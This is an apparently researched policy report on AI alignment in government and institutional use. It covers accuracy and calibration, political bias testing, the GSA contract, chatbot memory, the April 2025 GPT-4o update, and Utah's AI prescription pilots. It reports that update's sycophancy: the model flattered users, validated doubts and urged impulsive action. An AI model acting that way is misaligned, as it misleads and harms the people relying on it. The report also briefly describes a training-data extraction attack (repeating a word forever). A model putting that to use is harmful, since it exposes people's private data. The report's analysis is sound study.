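which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 60% sure would expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and would do better to say that it doesn't know.

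OpenAI reported that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined the remaining 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. An agency that compared accuracy alone would buy o4-mini, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OMB suggests that agencies ask for scores on honesty and accuracy, and they could learn much more by asking for separate rates of wrong answers and refusals.

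The duty to acknowledge uncertainty also depends on calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model is 70% confident in each of 100 answers, about 70 of them will be correct. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured calibration on part of MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, before and after post-training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points to 7.4. One would expect this rise if preference training makes a model much more likely to give a favoured answer without making that answer more likely to be true.

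Calibration remains poor on hard questions, though it has improved. On *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-level questions, GPT-4o got 2.7% right and had a calibration error of 89 points, so it was nearly always confident in answers that were wrong. GPT-5, released in August 2025, got 25.3% right with an error of 50 points. The exam's creators kept only questions that earlier models had failed, which makes the errors larger than they would be in ordinary office work. These figures are based on the confidence that models state in words, whereas OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration from the network's internal probabilities, so the two tests aren't comparable.

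A government can therefore partly specify truth-seeking. It can set a maximum rate of wrong answers on questions from its own work and require the model to decline to answer when unsure. No vendor could deliver a model that is always truthful, so it isn't sensible to require one.

### Is a model neutral until someone interferes?

The neutrality principle seems to assume that a model is a neutral tool unless a developer puts ideology into it. A base model might look like such a tool, since nobody has yet trained it to prefer one answer to another. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), David Rozado gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 chatbots and several base models. Most of the chatbots scored left of centre, while the base models scored close to the middle. But Rozado warns that the base models' answers were often incoherent, and random answers also average out near the middle.

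A base model also continues a left-wing blog as readily as a right-wing one, so no agency could use it to answer letters from the public.

Developers have to train a model to stay out of politics. A model asked whether abortion should be legal is likely to give an even-handed summary only because raters preferred such summaries to frank opinions or because it was trained on examples of them. Fortune (2025) reports that Anthropic has trained Claude for "even-handedness" since early 2024. Preference data ranks some answers above others, and someone chose the raters and wrote their instructions.

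Those instructions also have to separate the questions that deserve a balanced answer from those that don't. Most people would want a model to set out both sides on tax rates and to say plainly that slavery was wrong. But Americans disagree about whether some other questions, such as what schools should teach about race or gender, have two reasonable sides. A developer has to draw the line somewhere, and some people will regard its choice as ideological wherever it does. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be truly neutral, but they conclude that developers can still approximate neutrality and suggest ways to do so.

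Defenders of the order can fairly reply that civil servants and judges have values too, yet governments require them to be impartial and can usually recognise a serious breach. The intent rule is narrower, since it concerns slant that a developer adds on purpose and hides. For example, most users would never see xAI's instruction to Grok 3 about sources critical of Musk and Trump. A contract can forbid such instructions, and an agency that reads the prompt can detect them. Rozado also showed that a modest amount of fine-tuning on political text could push a model to the left or the right, so a developer could also add slant deliberately through training.

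This is a good defense of the ban on hidden slant. It is a weaker defense of the demand that a model be neutral, and of the Energy clause, under which a contractor may lose money over a slant it neither wanted nor knew about. Such a contractor needs to know how the government will measure neutrality.

### Measuring political slant

Political questionnaires are a weak test of a model's neutrality. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models gave different answers when they could reply freely than when they had to pick an option, and that rewording the question could also change the result. The questionnaires also don't resemble ordinary use, since hardly anyone asks a chatbot to fill one in.

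Paired prompts are closer to real use. A tester asks a model to explain why the Democratic approach to health care is better, then makes the same request for the Republican approach. Both essays may be one-sided, because the tester asked for that. The model fails if one is three careful paragraphs and the other is a short list of points with a warning attached. This is a matched-pair test in which only the political side changes.

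Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. The judge rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic designed the test and used its own model to grade the answers, although two competitors' models scored highest. The one-point gap between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance.

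A model that scores 94% could still favour one party in the other 6% of cases. In a test of 1,350 pairs, that 6% is 81 pairs. If 41 of them favoured one party and 40 the other, the model would be slightly inconsistent but not slanted. If the split were 70 to 11, the difference would be 59, while chance alone would typically produce a difference of about nine. A government whose contract bars models from systematically favouring a party therefore needs to know the split as well as the score.

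OpenAI tested its models for political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from strongly liberal to strongly conservative, and looked for faults such as stating a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed any sign of political bias. That estimate covers all answers, and most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes, code and homework. If one answer in 100 concerned politics, the same figure would allow bias in up to 1% of political answers.

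Both companies used language models to grade answers. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked the public instead, in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025). More than 10,000 Americans gave about 180,000 ratings of answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as leaning left, and both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left slant overall. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people rated the answers as less slanted, so an agency could remove some of the perceived slant with a system prompt.

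The public's ratings are consistent with Anthropic's results because the tests measure different things. A model can help both sides equally well with their essays and still sound left-wing when someone asks it a direct question about gun control. An accurate answer may also seem left-wing because the facts support the left on that issue, so perceived slant doesn't prove inaccuracy. Newer models have replaced all of those in the three studies, so an agency buying a model today would have to run the tests again.

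### When truth and neutrality conflict

If accurate answers sometimes look partisan, a vendor may be unable to satisfy both principles. Suyash Fulay and colleagues found reason to worry about this in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024). They trained reward models, the networks that score answers during preference training, on data sets of true and false statements, mostly about everyday facts and science. They then had the reward models score some 13,000 pairs of political statements, one from each side of the same topic. For example, one statement might be that the government should heavily subsidise health care, and the other that private markets keep it affordable.

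The reward models tended to score the left-leaning statement in such pairs higher, and larger models did so more strongly. Most of the statements are opinions, so training for truth should arguably have had no effect on their scores. The lean was strongest on climate, energy and labour unions, and was weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Existing reward models, trained on ordinary human preferences, also leaned left.

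The result has several possible explanations. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, and it may have written the left-leaning ones in a style closer to the true statements. Fulay and colleagues checked for simple differences in wording and for political content in the truth data, and neither accounted for the lean. The reward models may also have learned in pretraining that scientific-sounding text and left-leaning text often appear together. Or some of the left-leaning statements, most plausibly those about climate, may have rested on better-supported facts. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and because it tested reward models, its result may not hold for finished chatbots.

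Later research on people supports the idea that an even-handed standard of truth can produce uneven results. Thomas Renault, Mohsen Mosleh and David Rand (2025) studied Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. A note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another both find it helpful, so neither side controls the system. Republicans' posts attracted notes calling them misleading more often than Democrats' posts did. This finding reflects what people posted on one website during one period, and does not show which party is right on policy. But a chatbot that judged the same posts accurately would also have faulted one side more often, and a simple count of its judgments would make it look biased.

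This problem is acute in the Energy clause, which requires factual answers but also forbids a model's default answers from disadvantaging any "viewpoint". An accurate answer about coal disadvantages the viewpoint that burning it does not warm the planet. A sensible contracting officer would put accuracy first, but the Department of Energy doesn't tell its officers to. Energy and climate were also among the topics where Fulay and colleagues found the strongest lean.

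OMB doesn't rank the principles either, although it notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. One workable rule would be to require accuracy on questions of fact and balance on questions of value, though vendors and agencies would still argue over which questions are which.

### The Pentagon and Claude

A dispute in early 2026 showed how broadly an official could interpret bias. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon refused any limits beyond those set by law. After the talks failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which kept defence contractors from using Claude in military work.

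Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, defended the decision partly by pointing to Claude's training. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, quotes him complaining that the model has a "policy bias based on their constitution, their culture, their people". Michael accepted Boeing using Claude on commercial jets but not on fighter jets, because he didn't trust what it might output. He told CNBC that Claude had "a different policy preference", according to Quartz's *Claude would 'pollute' the Pentagon's supply chain, a top official says* (2026).

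Michael was right that a developer's choices shape a model's answers. But the constitution, a document of principles that Anthropic uses in training, is a poor example of hidden slant because it is public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*, reports that the company published a new version in January. Publishing a model's specifications is one way a vendor can comply with the executive order. The order's principles didn't bind the Pentagon here anyway, because OMB exempts national security systems and only encourages agencies to apply the principles to them.

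Michael's more practical fear was that a model might refuse during an operation. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*, quotes him imagining that "some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened." A buyer can test for this far more easily than for a policy preference, by giving several models the same few thousand realistic military tasks and counting refusals and errors. In the remarks that Albergotti and Ma quote, Michael cites no such test and no example of Claude producing a worse design for a fighter than for an airliner.

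The courts have not settled whether Claude is biased. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the government won in September. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the judges ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon had enough grounds to consider relying on Claude a security risk. A judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation unlawful the month before.

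### A government that specifies the values

China's government asks for models with particular values. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require services open to the public in mainland China to uphold "core socialist values", and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state or undermines national unity. Providers must also take steps to make answers more accurate and reliable.

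The Chinese standards committee TC260 set numerical requirements for this in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 types of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by training a model to avoid politics.

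The Chinese rules describe training more realistically than the US order does. They treat a model's values as something a developer sets and can measure, and they give a pass mark, which neither Trump nor OMB does. They are also far more coercive, because they apply to what the public may use, while the US order applies only to what the government buys. Truth and the approved values also conflict more sharply in China, because a model can't give an accurate account of the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989 and satisfy the censors.

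The comparison is uncomfortable for the United States mainly because an undefined standard of neutrality could become a set of approved values. Four civil liberties and technology groups, including EPIC, made this argument in August 2026 about a draft contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the federal government. They warned that nobody had explained how to measure terms such as "objectivity", and that an administration could use this gap to press developers to change their models for political ends (EPIC, 2026).

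### What survived in the standard contract

GSA, a large buyer, tried in successive drafts to make neutrality enforceable and then mostly gave up. The March 2026 draft named DEI as an example of dogma. It required only "commercial efforts" to comply, according to the law firm Jenner & Block. In June GSA dropped that qualifier, so contractors would have had to ensure that a model followed the principles. It also removed the mention of DEI and gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix faults, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026).

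According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a note by the law firm Wiley, the final clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies where an LLM is a material feature of the purchase and handles government data. GSA cut most of the wording about unbiased principles and the ban on partisan judgments. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to favour accuracy and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). A vendor can keep this promise, and the wording correctly separates training a model from configuring it.

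Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and said the edits reflected how unworkable the original requirement was, both technically and contractually (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). The executive order still binds GSA, so it couldn't drop the subject entirely. The clause no longer lists the principles, but contractors must still hand over documents about them on request.

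The government also kept the right to run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and to suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she supports testing for bias but doesn't know what ideological content means. GSA could answer her by publishing its test prompts, its list of contested topics and the score a model needs to pass. Vendors would then know what standard their models had to meet, and voters could judge whether the list of topics was fair.

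## Who watches a model after release, and does it keep learning?

GSA can test a model after buying it because its contract includes that right. Read together, two British texts could suggest that such checking happens automatically, with a person supervising a chatbot as it learns from each conversation. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary tells judges that public chatbots "remember every question that you ask them" and can use the information to answer other people. In *AI Insights*, the UK government names human review and RLHF as the two main mechanisms for human involvement and oversight.

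An ordinary chatbot's weights stay the same from one conversation to the next, until the developer releases a new version. The people whose ratings shaped the model don't see the answers it gives to a court or a government department.

### Four kinds of memory

"Remember" could mean several things, and they carry different risks.

| Kind of memory | What happens | Do the weights change? | How the text could reach someone else |
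|---|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | The chat program sends the earlier messages again with each new one | No | A shared screen or account |
| Stored history | The company keeps the chat on its servers | No | A software fault, a break-in, a court order or a member of staff |
| Later training | The company uses some chats to train a future version | Yes, in that version | Only if the new version memorises the text |
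| Memorised text | A model reproduces a passage from its training data | No, training changed them earlier | A prompt that happens to bring the passage out |

If a judge pastes a witness's address into a public chatbot, the model can use it for the rest of that conversation because the address stays in the prompt. *AI Insights* correctly lists conversation history among the things a system usually adds to a user's question. When the judge starts a new conversation, the address normally drops out of the prompt, and the model has learned nothing from it. Some products do carry details from a user's old chats into new ones, but they do this by adding text to that user's prompts.

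The company still has the address on its servers. Whether the address is used in later training depends on the company, the type of account and the user's settings. In autumn 2025, when the judiciary last revised its guidance, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all train on consumers' chats unless the user opted out, but excluded business customers' chats by default.

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advises judges to turn off chat history, which should keep their data out of training and lead to permanent deletion after 30 days. This advice matches ChatGPT's controls in 2023, when one switch governed both history and training. OpenAI separated them in 2024, so users can now keep their history and still opt out of training. The 30-day period didn't apply to Gemini. With the equivalent setting off, Google kept chats for up to 72 hours, but could keep those its human reviewers had seen for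 up to three years, even if the user deleted them.

If the address did go into training, a later model might repeat it to a stranger. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 memorised passages from GPT-2, including one with a person's name, phone number and address. Post-training doesn't remove this risk. Milad Nasr and colleagues showed in 2023 that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever could make it stop replying in its usual chat style and print passages from its training data.

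A model is much less likely to reproduce a passage that appears only once in its training data. Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that models produced a sequence that appeared ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. A model is therefore unlikely to memorise a question that a judge asks only once. It is more likely to memorise a witness statement, because the judge and both sides' lawyers might each paste it into the same chatbot.

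So a judge's question could eventually affect an answer to someone else, but only if the company selects that chat for training, the new model memorises it and another user's prompt brings it out. The judiciary leaves out these steps and describes chatbots as if they put every question straight into a shared memory. If they did, its advice to turn off chat history, which stops chats from being used for training, would make no difference. The judiciary warned only that information "could become publicly known", but *Judicial guidance on AI*, in Today's Family Lawyer, tells lawyers that AI will use it in responses to similar queries.

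### Why the advice is still right

Judges should enter nothing confidential, as they are advised, because text can leak even if the model never learns from it. In March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. For several months in 2025, a US court order in a copyright case made OpenAI keep consumer chats that users had deleted, so a judge who relied on the 30-day deletion limit during that time would have been wrong. Sending a sealed document to an outside company may also breach confidentiality even if nobody there reads it.

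New York's courts give similar advice but base it on who controls the AI system, which is a better reason because judges can follow the rule without knowing how a chatbot's memory works. According to the CADE Project's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*, judges and staff may not put confidential or identifying information into AI systems that the courts don't control. The ban covers party names, docket numbers and even public court records, since a court may seal a case later. It is stricter than the English rule, which allows information already in the public domain.

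The English explanation makes it harder to judge a tool that the courts control. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) reports that English judges may use only approved tools, with UK data storage, enterprise data protection and no web access. These safeguards make sense because the main risk comes from where the company keeps a chat, who can read it and what the contract lets the company do with it. Storing the data in Britain would hardly help if chatbots inevitably learned from every question.

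People who think a chatbot remembers everything may also wrongly expect it to retain their corrections. If a judge corrects a chatbot's account of a limitation period, it will probably make the same mistake the next week, because the correction was no longer in the prompt once the conversation ended.

### One wrong deadline

An example shows how human review differs from RLHF. Suppose a civil servant asks a chatbot to draft a letter refusing someone a benefit. The draft says the claimant has three months to ask for a review, but the rules allow only one month.

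A colleague who has to approve the letter can check the deadline against the rules and correct any mistake before the letter goes out. She can also look for the same mistake in earlier letters and add the correct deadline to the template. *AI Insights* accurately describes this oversight as having people "review, correct and approve system output".

RLHF happened months earlier. The raters may have seen some official letters and preferred those that gave a definite date, which would have made the model more likely to include one. They had almost certainly never seen this department's rules. No rater reads the letter the chatbot writes, and RLHF does not check its deadline against the rules.

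The civil servant could click the thumbs-down button. The developer might use that rating to train a later version, but by then the claimant would have had the letter for months and might have missed the real deadline.

In *AI Insights*, the government defines RLHF as a way to align a system with "preferences and values monitored by a human operator". "Monitored" suggests someone watching a system at work. The definition's heading covers human involvement as well as oversight, and RLHF does involve people. A department could train its own model on its staff's ratings, which would give it some control over how the model behaves, but it would still need someone to check the letters the model writes.

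A department that counts RLHF as oversight may also count the same safeguard twice. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's 10,000 draft letters contain a serious mistake, and a reviewer catches 90% of them. About 20 bad letters will go out. A manager who treats RLHF as a second check that also catches 90% would expect only two. But the 2% comes from testing the finished chatbot, so it already includes the effect of RLHF. If the manager decides that RLHF is enough and drops the reviewer, 200 bad letters will go out. Even the reviewer's 90% catch rate is a high estimate if reviewers tend to trust what they read.

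The department would lose accountability as well as accuracy. Its own reviewer knows the local rules, answers to the department and can be asked to explain a decision. The developer's raters followed the developer's instructions and have no power to withdraw a letter. A claimant who complains needs an official who was responsible for the decision, but nobody at the department can name the raters.

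*AI Insights* also says people may need to check some or all of a system's output, and tells teams to keep records they can audit once the system is in use. A department that follows the whole document will have real oversight, but one that uses it as a checklist could tick "include humans" because its supplier used RLHF, which almost every chatbot supplier could claim.

In England, according to Rose, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it. Nothing the developer did beforehand reduces this duty. The judiciary has also run pilots on tasks such as summarising and transcription, partly to find out how much human checking each one needs.

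### The GPT-4o update

A model that doesn't learn from each conversation can still change, because its developer can replace it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

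OpenAI had already made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year since its launch, each with new post-training. The reward in this training combines several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

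OpenAI didn't publish the weight it gave each signal, but an invented example shows how adding one can reverse a preference. Suppose a user wants to leave his job for a business idea with an obvious flaw. On the main signal, a frank answer scores 1 and a flattering one 0.4. On the thumbs data, the frank answer scores 0.2 and the flattering one 1. The frank answer scores higher on the main signal alone, but if training averages the two signals, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.7 to 0.6. If β is 0.25 and the two answers were equally likely before training, the frank answer's probability would be about 92% after training on the main signal, but about 40% after training on the average.

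The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial was a weak safeguard against flattery, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the positive results from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

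OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which quickly reduced the problem without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

A teacher who tested ChatGPT on the Wednesday before the GPT-4o update could have been using a new model on Saturday, the same new model with a different system prompt on Monday morning, and the old model again by the following Wednesday. She would probably have known every version as GPT-4o. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

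ChatGPT learned from its users in this case, though not in the way the English judiciary describes. OpenAI collected ratings from many people, chose to use them and trained a new version. OpenAI also monitored the model after release, and this worked within days, but the monitoring looked for patterns across a huge number of conversations. OpenAI could withdraw the model, but that could not undo the advice people had already received.

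OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, to let concerns about behaviour block a release, and to announce even subtle updates. Those changes should help institutions, but institutions still need to run their own tests. *AI Insights* requires testing before any model change, which a department can manage if it runs the model itself. If its staff use a public chatbot, the department may learn of a change only afterwards. A model card an agency collected under M-26-04 may likewise describe a version the vendor has since replaced.

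Some developers sell access to a fixed, dated version of a model, which gives an institution time to test the next one before switching. But developers eventually retire old versions, as OpenAI did with davinci-003.

### Rules for a changed model

Regulators have to decide when a changed model needs to be checked again. The European Commission looks mainly at how much training the change took. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to plan their changes and tests in advance. Utah has doctors check what an AI tool prescribes.

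| Approach | What leads to a check or new duties | What the regulator relies on | If the original developer retrains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Another company uses more than a third of the original training compute | The amount of training | It remains the same model, and the developer updates its documents |
| FDA change control plan | A planned change to a medical device | Tests agreed in advance | The device's manufacturer must run the tests, if it knows about the change |
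| Utah staged review | A new tool starts issuing prescriptions | Doctors' reviews of its decisions | Later reviews may reveal a problem |

The EU's AI Act, which the European Commission interpreted in guidelines in 2025, gives duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used for the original. The company then has to document only its own changes and new training data.

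A rough calculation shows how high that threshold is. Training takes about 6 × weights × tokens arithmetic operations. For the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model, with 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, that is about 10^24, so the threshold is roughly 3.5 × 10^23. If a hospital fine-tuned the model on 20,000 discharge letters, each with 2,000 tokens of notes and text, and went through them three times, it would use about 2.3 × 10^19 operations, or one fifteen-thousandth of the threshold.

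The threshold is based on the theory that more training means a more important change. This is reasonable for a model's general abilities, which depend heavily on compute, and it spares small companies from documenting a model they barely changed. It works badly for behaviour, because training on a small set of insecure code examples was enough to change how GPT-4o behaves.

Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that a modification above the compute threshold is presumed to do so. The Commission could therefore decide that a smaller modification counts, although it expects few current modifications to reach the threshold. The law firm Freshfields notes that a modifier who can't find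 or estimate the original model's training compute should use a threshold of one third of 10^25 operations if the model has systemic risk.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the original provider, by contrast, never creates a new model by training an existing one further, including by fine-tuning. GPT-4o would therefore legally have remained the same model after its update, even though its behaviour changed enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update. Developers must keep their documentation up to date, and those whose models pose systemic risks must keep assessing those risks. But a hospital can't assume that last year's test results still apply just because the law treats the model as the same one.

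The FDA comes closer to checking behaviour. Under guidance it finalised in December 2024, a maker can seek advance approval for changes to an AI device by submitting a plan that describes the retraining, the tests and the risks. For example, the maker of a tool that detects eye disease might plan to retrain it on photographs from a new camera and release the new version only if it still finds 95% of cases. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

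Under this approach, the maker has to describe the retraining, but the release depends on the test results. Its main weakness is that somebody has to think of the right test beforehand. OpenAI tested its update before release but missed the sycophancy because it had no launch test for it. If a device is built on another company's chatbot, its maker also can't follow a plan for changes it doesn't hear about.

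### A doctor's name on the prescription

Utah relies most directly on checking the AI's outputs. In October 2026, it began a one-year pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that physicians review the prescriptions in three stages, which *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For the next 500, the AI issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews only a sample each week.

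The AI can choose only from approved topical treatments, and it doesn't handle severe acne. These limits don't depend on how well the model was trained. They also make a late review less dangerous, since a physician who spots an unsuitable cream the next day can usually stop the treatment before it does much harm, which would not be true of many other drugs.

Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases. If physicians disagreed with 4%, they would object to about four of the first 100 patients' prescriptions, which they review before the prescriptions go out, and about 20 of the next 500, which they review afterwards. Physicians can also be wrong, so agreement doesn't prove accuracy, and the company chose to publish the figure. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the office verifies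 companies' key figures and that a tool that misses a benchmark can't advance to lighter checks.

An earlier Utah pilot shows why regulators need to look closely at the benchmarks. The company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed in October 2025, requires the company to report each month how often physicians agree with the AI's approvals and, separately, with its refusals. Separate rates matter because a tool that approved every request could still score well overall if most requests deserved approval.

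Doctronic could originally move to lighter review after 250 prescriptions in total. Common drugs could have made up nearly all of these, leaving some types of medicine almost untested. Utah now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines and has removed two drugs from the list. The state's medical board had pressed for better supervision. In April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter of concern about the pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

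Every prescription in these pilots carries a licensed physician's name. This makes someone legally responsible, but patients could easily assume the physician checked the prescription. In Nolla's second stage, the physician sees it only after the AI has issued it, and in the third stage the physician may never see it.

State approval doesn't settle whether a tool also needs federal review. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's tool is a medical device that needs FDA review. Utah says its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority.

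Another weakness of staged review is that the evidence comes from the version of the tool that doctors checked. Suppose Nolla is treating 200 patients a week in the third stage, and a physician samples 20 of them. An update raises the share of unsuitable prescriptions from 1% to 5%, or ten a week. The physician would have about a 36% chance of seeing none of them in the first week (0.95^20), and might put a single one down to bad luck. Under the first stage's rules, a physician would have read all ten before any patient got them.

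The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires all parties to approve changes to Nolla's protocol in writing. If the protocol specifies the model version, the state might be able to ask for new tests before an update. The simplest test would be to have a physician again approve the next 100 patients' prescriptions whenever the model changes.

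## Do mistaken beliefs about alignment change how far people rely on AI?

A physician who reviews an AI tool's prescriptions must decide how closely to read each one and which faults to look for. Official guidance could affect that decision, but only if it changes what she believes about the tool and that belief changes how she reviews its prescriptions. Experiments give some support to both steps, but most tested much cruder messages than a glossary entry on alignment, and people's beliefs changed more readily than their behaviour.

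### From a description to a belief

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu and colleagues had 310 people try a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers first told each person either that the chatbot cared about users, that it had no motives, or that it would try to deceive them. About half the people talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, and the rest to ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows simple rules. In the MIT news article *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, Zewe reports how many people believed each description.

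| What the researchers told people | Share who believed it | Trust in the GPT-3 chatbot (1 to 7) | Trust in ELIZA (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| It cares about you | 88% | 5.13 | 1.83 |
| It has no motives | 79% | 4.59 | 1.88 |
| It will try to deceive you | 44% | 3.81 | 2.02 |

The GPT-3 chatbot was the same in all three groups, so the 1.3-point gap between the "cares" and "deceive" groups came from a single statement. The statement made no detectable difference to trust in ELIZA. People mostly agreed that ELIZA often talked nonsense, and it is hard to believe that a program cares about you when it can't follow what you are saying. Descriptions may therefore matter more when a chatbot performs well, which would make them more important now than in 2023.

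Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, tested something closer to official guidance than a description of motive, because it included an account of training. They showed 470 American adults with no specialist knowledge either no video or one of three videos, each under five minutes long. All three videos had the same short explanation of how LLMs learn from data. One then presented LLMs as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and covered what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions.

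People then rated how far LLMs have 40 mental capacities, such as intentions or memory. Those who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 out of 7, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The machine and tool videos hardly affected these ratings. But people who had watched any video were more confident in their ratings than people who had watched none (4.95 versus 4.47), even though the two groups gave about the same ratings overall. A short official explanation might likewise make judges more confident in what they already thought about AI.

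Researchers know less about what people believe about alignment in particular. According to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026), a common view is that fine-tuning and RLHF add a thin, detachable layer to a neutral model. That view is wrong because this training changes the model's own weights. A judge could get a similar idea from the phrase "prompt rejection" in the English guidance, but researchers would have to ask judges to find out whether they do.

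### From a belief to reliance

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do, so one can occur without the other. A teacher may distrust a chatbot and still use its lesson plan because class is the next morning.

Chen and colleagues measured reliance in a second experiment, with 604 new participants and the same videos. Each person answered eight obscure factual questions, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach, with help from an invented LLM called Theta. Theta was wrong half the time, and half of its explanations contained contradictions. People chose Theta's answer 75.1% of the time after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video, 76.6% after the companion video and 75.8% after no video. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the videos changed people's beliefs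 but not how much they relied on the answers overall.

The machine video did change which answers people accepted. When Theta contradicted itself, people who had watched that video agreed with it 57% of the time, compared with roughly 64% in the other groups. When Theta was consistent, they agreed with it 87% of the time, slightly more often than the others did. This suggests they had become more selective rather than more sceptical in general. The result is encouraging for those who want official guidance to explain how models work, but the effect is modest and comes from one experiment on trivia. Half of the self-contradictory answers were correct, so rejecting them didn't necessarily help people get the question right.

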